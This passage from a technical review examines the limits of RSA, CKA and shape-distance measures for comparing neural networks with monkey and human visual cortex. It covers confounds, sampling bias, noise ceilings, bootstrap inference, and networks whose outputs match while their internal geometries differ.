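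They chose the ten locations by computer search. They measured how far apart the categories were in the ordinary network's last convolutional layer, just before the classifier. They then generated random layouts of ten pixels and kept those in which the distances between pixels had a rank correlation above 0.70 with the distances between categories. Small adjustments raised the correlation above 0.90. For comparison, they made layouts whose distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances.

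The networks trained with the extra pixel relied on it completely, classifying almost perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was absent. The ordinary network did equally well either way. Yet on images with the pixel, the networks with matching layouts had about the same similarity scores with the ordinary network as another ordinary network would. Scores were much lower for networks with uncorrelated layouts and lower still for those with negative ones. On images without the pixel, all three groups had similarly low scores.

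The score was high only in layouts where the distances between pixels followed the distances between categories, even though the pixel predicted the category perfectly in every layout. If the pixel networks had learned ordinary visual features and only their final classifiers depended on the pixel, the layout should not have affected the score.

The choice of test images may have strengthened the effect. Because CIFAR-10 photographs vary so much within a category, the researchers computed the scores on 50 images, the five most typical from each category. This makes the RDM depend more on differences between categories and less on differences within a category, such as those between individual dogs.

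### Matching monkey and human cortex

The third study compared networks with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway important for recognising objects. It used existing recordings from two macaques viewing 3,200 images in eight categories, such as faces, fruits and chairs. The researchers added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each image, because networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few examples. They arranged the eight patch positions to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' RDM. They trained the patch networks from scratch to rule out leftover knowledge of natural images.

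On images with the patch, these networks' RSA scores did not differ significantly from that of a network trained on ordinary photographs (p = 0.38). Networks with uncorrelated or negatively correlated patch positions scored significantly lower. These scores came from an RDM averaged by category, with 28 distances. When Dujmović and colleagues compared all 3,200 images individually, the patch networks with matching positions scored higher than the ordinary network. Using about 35 times as many images as the usual 92 therefore did not prevent a misleadingly high score.

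However, the monkeys had never seen the patches. They viewed the original images and the networks viewed altered copies, whereas RSA normally gives both systems the same stimuli. The study shows that a code for patch position can reproduce the geometry of IT cortex, but it does not test the case that worries critics most, in which a brain and a network view the same image and respond to different parts of its content.

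The matching layouts were also deliberately fitted. The search adjusted the 16 coordinates of eight patches in a plane to match 28 distances. Naturally occurring confounds are not fitted to a monkey's RDM, so a sceptic could accept the first three studies and still doubt that they matter in practice.

The fourth study was meant to answer this doubt. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the categories in most image sets form a hierarchy. A dog is more like a cat than a ship in shape, and probably also in colour and texture, so each of these features may give roughly the same pattern of distances. They used the images from the 2008 comparison of monkeys and humans, which fall into six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. They trained networks on 818 of the images and tested them on the familiar 92.

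This time the researchers placed the diagnostic pixels by hand, based on the category hierarchy rather than the brain data. They grouped the pixels for animate categories together and, within that group, the pixels for faces. On images with these pixels, networks trained on five such arrangements had RSA scores with human IT cortex that did not differ significantly from those of normally trained networks (p = 0.65). Networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

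Category structure alone can make two RDMs correlate. Suppose the same pattern of distances between categories accounts for a fraction v<sub>1</sub> of the variance among the entries of one RDM and v<sub>2</sub> in another, and everything else in the two RDMs is unrelated. The Pearson correlation between them is then √(v<sub>1</sub>v<sub>2</sub>). If categories account for half the variance in each, the correlation is 0.5, even though the two systems tell one face from another in unrelated ways.

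This fourth study is the most realistic of the four, but its hierarchy was chosen to match human IT cortex, which was already known to separate animate from inanimate things more strongly than it separates faces from bodies. Any system that encodes those categories in that arrangement will score well, whether it detects them by shape, by texture or from a stray pixel. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences about mechanism are probable as well as possible. The simulations firmly support the claim that such mistakes are possible, but they do not measure how often they occur. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether confounds produced the scores in published studies.

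### Why a confound need not match everything

A confound can raise a score by matching only the feature that dominates the distances between responses, even if that feature is a small part of what a system computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks reached perfect accuracy on both, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When plotted along their two main axes of variation, the responses formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature.

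Distances exaggerate this imbalance. Suppose two networks compute the same easy feature but unrelated hard ones. Each feature has its own axis and is 0 or 1 equally often. If the easy feature accounts for 90% of the response variance in each network and the hard one for 10%, the correlation between their squared distances over many random inputs is 0.9²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.99. The networks would look almost identical even though their hard features are unrelated.

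### Evidence from images without planted confounds

Some evidence comes from images that nobody had altered to add a confounding feature. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used the same macaque recordings, which are part of Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. The images show objects in various poses on random backgrounds. The researchers fitted a linear regression from network responses to neural responses and tested it on 168 pairs of images. They gave the network either the image the monkey had seen or an image of the same object in the same pose on a different background. Swapping the background cut predictive accuracy by more than half for the four networks they tested.

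A score meant to measure how similarly monkeys and networks recognise objects therefore depended heavily on the backgrounds. This is not a clear case of mimicry, because neurons in IT cortex may respond to backgrounds themselves, in which case the networks and the monkeys shared a real sensitivity to them. The score also came from regression, not RSA. The experiment is strong evidence against reading the score as a measure of object recognition, but weaker evidence that the networks and the monkeys were responding to different features that varied together. Malhotra and Bowers note that the predictions that survived the swap could still arise this way, with the networks' responses to texture predicting the cortex's responses to shape.

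RSA scores for human visual cortex also show a modulation effect, meaning that they change with the stimuli. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues cite work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam in which scores were much lower after theoretically motivated changes to the images and for unfamiliar objects. A confound in the original images would explain this, as would a network that computes nearly the same thing as the cortex for familiar objects and something different for other stimuli. Either way, scores for the original images poorly predicted scores for other images.

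In a workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), the four researchers behind the simulations went further and argued that second-order confounds likely exist in the datasets of current and past research. Their main reason is that networks with high RSA scores against visual cortex fail to account for the results of most vision experiments in psychology. Confounds would explain this conflict, but the paper's demonstrations are again simulations. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) includes versions of both effects in its list of criticisms. It cites the workshop paper for the finding that RSA is not robust to changes in the input, which is close to the modulation effect. It also cites an earlier article by Bowers and others for the claim that networks can score as highly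 similar to brains while using different features, which is close to the mimic effect.

Category structure remains hard to separate from other kinds of similarity. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that very coarse training is enough to make networks resemble humans. The study measured the resemblance by rank-correlating network RDMs with RDMs from human fMRI, macaque recordings and people's similarity judgements. Learning a few broad distinctions may lead a network to many of the features that people use, but the broad distinctions may also produce much of the RSA score by themselves. The study chose each network's best layer on one group of stimuli and reported its score on another, which prevents a lucky choice of layer from inflating the result. This does not remove a confound that runs through all the stimuli,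 because both groups would contain it.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, states the critics' underlying principle that data agreeing with a claim support it only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. The claim that a network and IT cortex use the same features is false for the patch networks, yet RSA gave them the same score as the ordinary network. A high score on a single set of uncontrolled photographs is therefore weak evidence for shared features. The evidence would be stronger if the score stayed high after an experimenter had separated the likely confounds by design.

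### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Researchers can try to remove a confound statistically if they can measure it. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) did this for similarity between the raw inputs in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to evoke similar responses in the early layers of almost any network, even one with random weights. Two networks can therefore have similar RSMs merely because both received the same photographs.

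Their correction starts with K⁰, the similarity matrix of the inputs themselves. For each network, they subtract the multiple of K⁰ that best fits the network's RSM:

$$dK=K-\hat{\alpha}K^{0},\qquad \hat{\alpha}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^{0}_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^{0}_{ij})^{2}}$$

They then compare the remainders. Corrected RSA does the same with distances and computes Spearman's correlation between the two remainders. Corrected CKA needs one more step, because subtraction can leave a matrix that no set of response patterns could produce. Removing the matrix's negative eigenvalues and rescaling it fixes this.

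In their first example, Cui and colleagues used 20 photographs from CIFAR-10 and the first layer of ResNet-18, another image-classifying network. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA between the two random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the trained pair scored higher than the random pair, as one would expect, at 0.72 against 0.43.

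A larger experiment tested whether each measure could tell pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones in each of eight successive blocks of layers. In each trained pair, one network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the other on CIFAR-10. The researchers made the random networks either by adding noise to the weights or by shuffling them, so each measure has two detection rates.

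| Block | RSA | Corrected RSA | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18%, 88% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 8% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 4 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| 5 to 8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | at most 4% |

The correction helps a great deal in early layers but hardly at all in late ones. Flaws in the measures may not fully explain the failure in late layers, since Cui and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different image categories really do differ there. But they also acknowledge that the influence of the inputs may not be a separate term that can be subtracted, especially in deep layers. The comparisons with IT cortex in the patch experiments used a network's last convolutional layer, where the correction helps least.

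The correction also only slightly strengthens the relationship between similarity and function. The researchers trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy on corrupted photographs. They checked whether networks less similar to the most accurate one also differed more from it in accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.139 with plain CKA and 0.145 with the corrected version.

The method removes only similarity structure that is proportional to the input similarities, so it would miss the diagnostic pixels almost entirely. If two photographs have added pixels in different places, they differ at both places by an amount that does not depend on the distance between the places. The input matrix therefore does not reflect the layout that produced the mimicry. The method can miss texture, shape and category in the same way whenever they are not linear in raw pixel similarity.

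The correction can also remove too much. The system that responds with the amounts of red and green passes its input on unchanged, so its similarity matrix equals K⁰ and the remainder is zero. An early sensory area might also roughly preserve the similarities among its inputs. If two systems share a function that preserves these similarities, subtracting them removes the evidence that the systems share it.

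Researchers who suspect that a particular feature is a confound can subtract its dissimilarity matrix or balance the feature across categories. Both remedies require knowing what the feature is. Dujmović and colleagues point out that natural images contain millions of features and combinations of features, and that a confound may be present throughout the dataset. They know of no statistical method that removes all confounds under those conditions.

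### Shared geometry and shared mechanism

Defenders of RSA can reply that the method was only ever meant to compare geometries. The patch networks did have a geometry like that of IT cortex on the images tested, and RSA correctly detected it, so by that standard they are not a counterexample. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen also see an advantage in ignoring how information is spread over individual neurons, since a later brain area that reads out the information can ignore this too.

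Dujmović and colleagues agree with much of this and say they are not condemning RSA. They object to a further inference that researchers often make. Cichy and colleagues (2016), for instance, found a correspondence between the RDMs of object-recognition networks and those of the human visual system, and concluded that the brain's visual hierarchy arises from the demands of categorising objects. A geometry does not show which neurons carry the information or which properties of the stimulus produced the geometry. The second omission matters to anyone who wants to know whether the brain identifies objects by shape or by surface reflectance. Working from the philosophy of science, Grujičić (2024) similarly concludes in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA does not provide enough evidence to establish that a network has the mechanism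 the brain uses.

The critics object less to RSA when one of the two matrices comes from an explicit hypothesis. For example, an experimenter can build an RDM from the luminance of each image and measure how well it matches a brain area's RDM. Luminance may still be confounded with something else, but the experimenter knows which feature is being tested and can compare rival hypotheses. When both matrices come from complex systems viewing natural images, a match does not reveal what either system responded to.

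Some philosophers would deny that anything is missing, because on their view the geometry is the representation. Dujmović and colleagues trace the dispute to the 1990s, when Paul Churchland proposed that a mental representation is a position in a space of neural activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same space, so no two people could share a concept. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell then developed a method, an ancestor of RSA, for comparing the relative positions of concepts in networks of different sizes. Churchland thought this settled the dispute. Fodor and Lepore replied that identical geometries can have different meanings. For example, one person might place "dog" low on size and in the middle on speed, while another places it low on usefulness and in the middle on furriness. Their argument is strongest for externalists, who hold that a representation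 gets its content from its relation to things in the world. Holists, who hold that content comes from relations among representations, can accept that matching geometries are matching representations by definition. But a holist who makes this claim for all stimuli still has to account for the modulation effect, in which a pixel network shared its geometry with an ordinary network only while the pixel was present.

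## Estimation error with few stimuli and few recorded units

Aliasing and confounds can mislead an experimenter even with perfect recordings of every unit. In real experiments, a score computed from a few dozen stimuli and a few hundred units may also be far from the score for all the units and the whole population of stimuli. This error can raise or lower the score, depending on the measure and on whether stimuli or units are scarce.

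### Why unrelated systems can have a high CKA

With few stimuli, the ordinary formula for linear CKA gives high scores to systems that have nothing in common. Suppose two systems have p and q units, and every response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of the first system's similarity matrix is a sum of p squared responses, so it averages p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of independent responses, so it averages 0, and its square averages p.

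When N and p are large, the diagonal contributes about Np² to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and the rest of the matrix contributes about N²p. The total is Np(p + N) for the first system and Nq(q + N) for the second. In the numerator of CKA, the products of matching off-diagonal entries cancel out on average, but the diagonal products are all positive and add up to about Npq. The score for unrelated systems is therefore

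$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{Npq}{\sqrt{Np(p+N)\,Nq(q+N)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+N/p)(1+N/q)}}$$

With 1,000 units in each system, this is about 0.95 for 50 stimuli and 0.09 for 10,000. It is 0.83 for the 92 pictures, 674 neurons and 316 voxels in the 2008 comparison of monkeys and humans, although that study used RSA, which avoids this bias. Random patterns across many units are almost equally long and almost perpendicular, so both similarity matrices are close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and therefore close to each other.

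Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had 10 to 250,000 columns. The formula predicts that CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. A debiased version of CKA stayed near zero throughout.

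They then looked for the same effect in brain data. They compared each layer of two image-classifying networks with fMRI responses to 720 photographs of objects and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854 photographs. MEG measures magnetic fields outside the head. Plain CKA was high even after they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Shuffling the brain responses, so that they no longer matched the right photographs, lowered it slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was about zero in both controls. With the real data, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still about zero for MEG, so the high plain CKA for MEG was not evidence that the networks and the brain responded alike to particular photographs.

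Searching for the best match raises scores further, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate any bounded similarity measure against chance, including when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers.

### Leaving out the diagonal

RSA avoids this particular bias because it correlates distances between different stimuli and leaves out the diagonal. If we shuffle one system's stimulus labels in every possible way, the Pearson correlations between the two RDMs average exactly zero, regardless of the number of stimuli or units. The average is zero only because Pearson correlation subtracts each RDM's mean distance. Without that subtraction, the cosine between two lists of squared distances is about 0.998 for unrelated random systems with 1,000 units each, because all the distances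 are nearly equal.

Noise can still distort an RDM. It adds to every ordinary squared distance, and if it adds the same amount to each, the shift doesn't change a correlation between RDMs. But Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, point out that noise can differ between stimuli or be correlated between some pairs, which gives the RDM a structure that comes from the experiment and not from the brain. Their remedy is a crossvalidated distance. The experimenter estimates the difference between two response patterns in two separate runs and takes the inner product of the two estimates. Noise that is independent between the runs averages out, so the result is correct on average, though it can be negative when the true distance is small.

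Debiased CKA also relies on leaving out self-comparisons. The true CKA depends on averages of kernel products over pairs of independently drawn stimuli. In a sample, N of the N² ordered pairs match a stimulus with itself, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that these pairs cause the bias. Deleting them is not quite enough, because centring subtracts averages that mix all the stimuli together. The standard estimator, which Song and colleagues developed, starts from the uncentred similarity matrices, sets their diagonals to zero to get K̃ and L̃, and computes

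$$\hat H(K,L)=\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{N-2}+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(N-1)(N-2)}\right]$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and **1** is a column of ones. The last two terms do the centring using only combinations of different stimuli. Debiased CKA is Ĥ(K, L) divided by the square root of the product of Ĥ(K, K) and Ĥ(L, L), and it can be negative.

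For the pictures of the dog, cat, car and cup, debiased CKA between systems A and B is 0.98, compared with 0.95 for plain CKA. But an estimator that is right on average can still vary widely. With four stimuli, only two independent numbers remain in each matrix after the correction, so the score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors in a plane. Two unrelated systems with many units would score above 0.9 about one time in seven.

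### Recording few units lowers the score

Debiased CKA, by contrast, gives too low a score when an experimenter records only a small part of each system. Its denominator compares each system with itself by summing over all pairs of recorded units, including each unit paired with itself. These self-pairs make the denominator too large, but they don't affect the numerator, which only pairs units from different systems.

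Chun and colleagues derived the size of this error for units scaled to equal variance. If Q<sub>a</sub> and Q<sub>b</sub> are the numbers of recorded units, the debiased score averages about

$$\mathrm{CKA}\times\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\times\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

The participation ratio γ measures how many dimensions a system's responses occupy. If λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance along the i-th principal axis of the responses, then γ = (Σλ<sub>i</sub>)²/Σλ<sub>i</sub>². It equals 10 when the responses vary equally along ten axes and not at all along the others. The table gives the average debiased score for two perfectly aligned systems, whose true CKA is 1.

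| Participation ratio | 50 units recorded | 200 units recorded | 1,000 units recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Adding stimuli does not help, because the formula already assumes many of them. If one system is an artificial network and the experimenter records all its units, only the brain's fraction remains under the square root.

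Murphy and colleagues took the zero scores for random matrices as evidence that debiased CKA does not depend on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that this holds only when the true CKA is zero, because multiplying zero by a scaling factor still gives zero. For similar systems, the score still depends on how many units the experimenter records.

Their own estimator leaves out self-pairs of units as well as self-pairs of stimuli. Wherever the calculation for one system multiplies its responses to stimuli i, j, l and m, it averages only over pairs of different units α and β:

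$$\frac{1}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}\Phi_{i\alpha}\Phi_{j\alpha}\Phi_{l\beta}\Phi_{m\beta}$$

where Φ<sub>iα</sub> is the response of unit α to stimulus i. This makes the numerator and the two parts of the denominator correct on average. Their ratio still has a small bias, which shrinks if researchers average each part over repeated samples before dividing.

Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on electrode recordings from two monkeys looking at photographs. They split the electrodes within a brain area into separate groups, which should be perfectly aligned on average. Plain and debiased CKA between the groups were well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator gave values close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

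The correction also changes comparisons between brain areas. With the new estimator, CKA between the two animals was about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, 0.45 for V4, an intermediate one, and 0.3 for IT. Networks also matched IT less closely than V1 in absolute terms, but relative to the agreement between animals, they matched all three areas about equally well. Plain and debiased CKA were unreliable for this comparison because their values for V4 and IT were still changing as electrodes were added, even when all of them were included.

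The method assumes that the recorded units are a random sample of the area, but electrode arrays record only from nearby neurons. Some of the difference between the animals may therefore come from where the arrays were placed.

An experimenter cannot reliably use the formula with a participation ratio measured in the same small recording. Fifty neurons can vary along at most 50 axes, so the measured ratio cannot exceed 50 even if the true one is 300. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual estimate is badly biased in small samples and gives a corrected one.

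Sparse recording also affects RSA. Sampling neurons at random adds random error to each distance, which pulls the correlation between two RDMs towards zero.

### Searching for the best rotation

Shape distances, another family of measures, rotate one system's responses to fit the other's as closely as possible and measure the remaining difference. With few stimuli and many units, the best rotation can fit chance agreements, so unrelated systems look similar. This bias has the same geometric cause as the one in plain CKA, because a rotation can bring any set of equally long, perpendicular patterns exactly onto another.

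Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, proved bounds on this error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in the squared distance per unit is at most proportional to p/√N, where p is the number of units and N is the number of stimuli. Halving this bound takes four times as many stimuli, and so does keeping it constant when the number of units doubles. They also constructed a case in which the error is proportional to √(p/N). The bound's dependence on N therefore can't be improved, but doubling the stimuli might be enough to compensate for doubling the units.

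One estimator lets the researcher limit the bias in exchange for more random variation, and it also gives a confidence interval. It was tested on recordings from mouse visual cortex by taking the 80 neurons with the clearest signals in each recording and comparing one half with the other. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and with 400 images the interval covered almost the whole range. With all 2,800 images, about thirty times as many as the usual 92, the true value was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75. The ordinary method gives a single score, which would not have shown this uncertainty.

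A low similarity can also reflect a real difference between representations, which a good estimator should detect. Two networks can learn different representations of the same task because their training data are noisy. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained networks on separate noisy datasets and measured how well a stimulus's nearest neighbours in one network predicted its neighbours in the other. The sample size in their title is the number of training examples, not test stimuli.

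Alignment rose steadily with the signal-to-noise ratio of the training data, but it was lowest near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough parameters to fit its training examples exactly. Umar and Laio derived the correlation between the representations that two two-layer linear networks with d inputs learn independently. When signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.17 with d/2 training examples, 0.09 with 1.1d and 0.80 with 5d. Using more stimuli to compare the networks would not remove these differences.

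### Pairs that share a stimulus

Standard formulas for the significance of a correlation do not apply to RDMs, because the distances in an RDM are not independent. Suppose two systems' responses to 92 stimuli consist only of independent noise. Within each system, two squared distances have a correlation of 0.25 if they share a stimulus, and each distance shares a stimulus with 180 others. The Pearson correlation between the two RDMs then has a standard deviation of about 0.054. If the 4,186 distances were independent, it would be 0.015. An experimenter who assumed independence would therefore place an RDM correlation of 0.05 more than three standard deviations above chance, when it is actually less than one standard deviation above.

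Diedrichsen et al. (2020) show that ignoring this dependence also makes it harder to tell models apart. They propose a whitened cosine similarity, which weights the distances to account for their correlated errors. In tests by Schütt and colleagues on mouse data, whitened measures distinguished brain areas better on average, though not in every case.

The label-shuffling test accounts for the dependence because it moves whole rows and columns together. Shuffling matrix entries individually would break the dependence, and Chang warns in a teaching notebook that this can give over-optimistic p-values.

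In a permutation test that relabels the stimuli, the lowest possible p-value is 1/24 for four stimuli and 1/720 for six. Symmetry in a model RDM raises this limit, because relabellings that leave the matrix unchanged all give the same score. Suppose a model predicts only that the dog resembles the cat and the car resembles the cup. Eight of the 24 relabellings leave its RDM unchanged, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/3 even if the model fits the data perfectly. For seven weekdays and a template that places them evenly around a circle, 14 of the 5,040 relabellings leave the template unchanged, so the limit is 1/360.

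Even a very low p-value is weak support for a model, because two RDMs usually correlate just from sharing the same stimuli. Schütt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with one another and with a noise ceiling.

### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is an estimate of the score a correct model would get, given the noise in the data and the differences between subjects. Researchers usually estimate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they find the RDM that best fits all subjects, which is typically an average of the subjects' RDMs after rescaling. No model can fit those data better. For the lower bound, they leave out one subject at a time, average the RDMs of the others, and correlate that average with the RDM of the subject left out.

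Tuckute and colleagues, for example, used the lower bound in their study of auditory cortex. They split the 165 sounds in ten ways and, for each split, correlated every participant's RDM for 82 test sounds with the average RDM of the other participants. Nili and colleagues checked the method on simulated data for 12 subjects, and the true model's score fell between the two bounds.

A model that reaches the noise ceiling has no detectable error on the tested stimuli. Noisy data lower the ceiling, so several models may reach it. Aliasing can also let a wrong model reach it, because the experimenter calculates the ceiling from the same stimuli. On the four directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a model with frequency 5 would reach the ceiling for a brain area with frequency 1, no matter how many subjects took part.

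### Would another set of stimuli favour the same model?

If one model scores higher than another, the difference might depend on the particular subjects or stimuli. A common test compares the two models' scores for each subject. It allows for variation between subjects but treats the stimuli as fixed.

Schütt and colleagues simulated experiments comparing two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, drawing a smaller set of stimuli for each experiment. One model often did better on that set by chance. With tests that allowed only for variation between subjects, up to 60% of experiments with 40 subjects showed a significant difference, when only 5% should have. Adding subjects raised this false-positive rate, because it gave a more precise measurement of a difference that existed only for those stimuli.

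The bootstrap can estimate how much a result would vary with new stimuli. The experimenter randomly draws N stimuli from the tested set with replacement, recalculates the scores, and repeats this many times. The distance between two copies of the same stimulus is always zero, so the analysis leaves it out. Resampling the subjects as well gives a two-factor bootstrap.

The simple two-factor version exaggerates the uncertainty because it counts measurement noise three times. Suppose differences between subjects contribute a variance of 1, differences between stimuli contribute 4, and noise contributes 2, so the true total is 7. Resampling only subjects gives 1 + 2 = 3, resampling only stimuli gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. Schütt and colleagues combine the three estimates to cancel the excess:

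$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}}=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subjects}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

In the example, this is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. The full formula includes small adjustments for the numbers of subjects and stimuli.

Some models have adjustable parameters, such as feature weights, and could score well by fitting noise. Schütt and colleagues therefore fit each model on some of the subjects and stimuli and test it on others, within every bootstrap sample. This crossvalidation leaves far fewer distances for testing. With 40 stimuli in five groups, each test group has eight stimuli and 28 distances. The tests use 140 of the 780 distances, because they exclude distances between stimuli in different groups. The result depends on how the stimuli are grouped, so the researchers repeat the split and subtract the variance that the choice of split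 adds.

They validated the method in three further settings: simulated fMRI data from the layers of an image-classifying network, resampled fMRI data from five people, and resampled recordings from mouse visual cortex. In each, they compared the estimated uncertainty with the actual variation over repeated experiments. In the network simulations, the corrected estimates were accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. With fewer than about 40 stimuli, the bootstrap over stimuli overestimated the uncertainty, which makes a test less sensitive but does not produce false positives. These results do not cover errors in the assumptions behind a model RDM. In the same simulations, wrong assumptions about how voxels average neural activity sometimes biased the comparison towards the wrong layer.

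The statistical guarantee covers new stimuli from the population that the experimenter sampled at random. Sometimes the experiment already includes the whole population, as in Schütt and colleagues' example of a finger-movement study that tested all five fingers. But resampling the 92 pictures of isolated objects cannot show which model would do better on natural scenes.

Resampling also cannot reveal a confound that is present throughout the population of stimuli. With the equally bright patches of red and green light, every bootstrap sample gives the two colour systems an RSA score of 1. The estimated uncertainty is therefore zero, which is correct for new patches of the same brightness but not for patches that vary in brightness.

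## Where function and geometry come apart even with every input tested

If an experimenter could test every possible input, record every unit and average away all noise, the similarity matrix would contain the system's whole kernel, which determines its internal responses up to a rotation or reflection. The matrix would still not determine the system's final output, which also depends on the readout, nor would the output determine the matrix.

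Two-bit functions are small enough to show both failures. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, a network can compute XOR in more than one way. Network D computes OR in one hidden unit and AND in another, then subtracts AND from OR. In Network E, one hidden unit responds when only the first bit is 1, another responds when only the second bit is 1, and the network adds their outputs.

| Input | D's hidden responses | E's hidden responses | Output of both |
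|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 11 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In D, the inputs 01 and 10 evoke the same response, and 00 and 11 are the farthest apart, with a squared distance of 2. In E, 00 and 11 evoke the same response, and 01 and 10 are the farthest apart. The other four pairs have a squared distance of 1 in both networks. The RSA score between D and E is therefore −1, the lowest possible, although the two networks give the same output for every input. Their linear CKA is 0.2.

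A network with D's hidden layer but a readout that uses only the OR unit computes OR instead of XOR, yet its RSA score with D is 1.

### Equivalent solutions in a linear network

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how much the hidden responses of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing its outputs. The network turns an input x into hidden responses W<sub>1</sub>x and then into outputs W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W<sub>1</sub> with QW<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> with W<sub>2</sub>Q⁻¹ changes the hidden responses to QW<sub>1</sub>x but leaves the outputs the same.

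For example, a network might report the amounts of red and green in a patch of light, with one hidden unit for each colour. One version of the network triples the response of the red unit and divides it by three at the readout. Another version does the same with green. Both give the right answer for every patch. But if red and green vary independently and by the same amount, the squared distances between patches in one version have a correlation of 2 × 9/(9² + 1²), or 0.22, with those in the other, over all pairs of patches. With a factor of ten instead of three, the correlation is 0.02.

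Many pairs of weight matrices achieve the lowest possible error on a given set of training data. Braun and colleagues divided these pairs into four types by what else each pair minimises. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Hidden-layer RSM |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
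| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub> | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden responses to the training inputs, plus size of W<sub>2</sub> | Unique, given the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W<sub>1</sub> plus size of W<sub>2</sub> | Unique, given the training data |

All least-squares solutions give the same output for every possible input, but their hidden layers can differ in almost any way. To illustrate this, the researchers trained a network to place items in a hierarchy of categories, and chose weights that arranged the hidden responses in the shape of an elephant. The resulting RSM was highly structured, but its structure was unrelated to the hierarchy.

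In the two minimum-norm types, the hidden responses can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which does not change the RSM. For the minimum representation-norm type, multiplying the hidden layer's RSM by itself gives the similarity matrix of the network's outputs. Two solutions of this type with equal RSMs on the training inputs must therefore have the same outputs on those inputs, up to a rotation or reflection. Even then, RSA cannot distinguish a network from one that swaps the outputs for "dog" and "cat", because a swap is a reflection.

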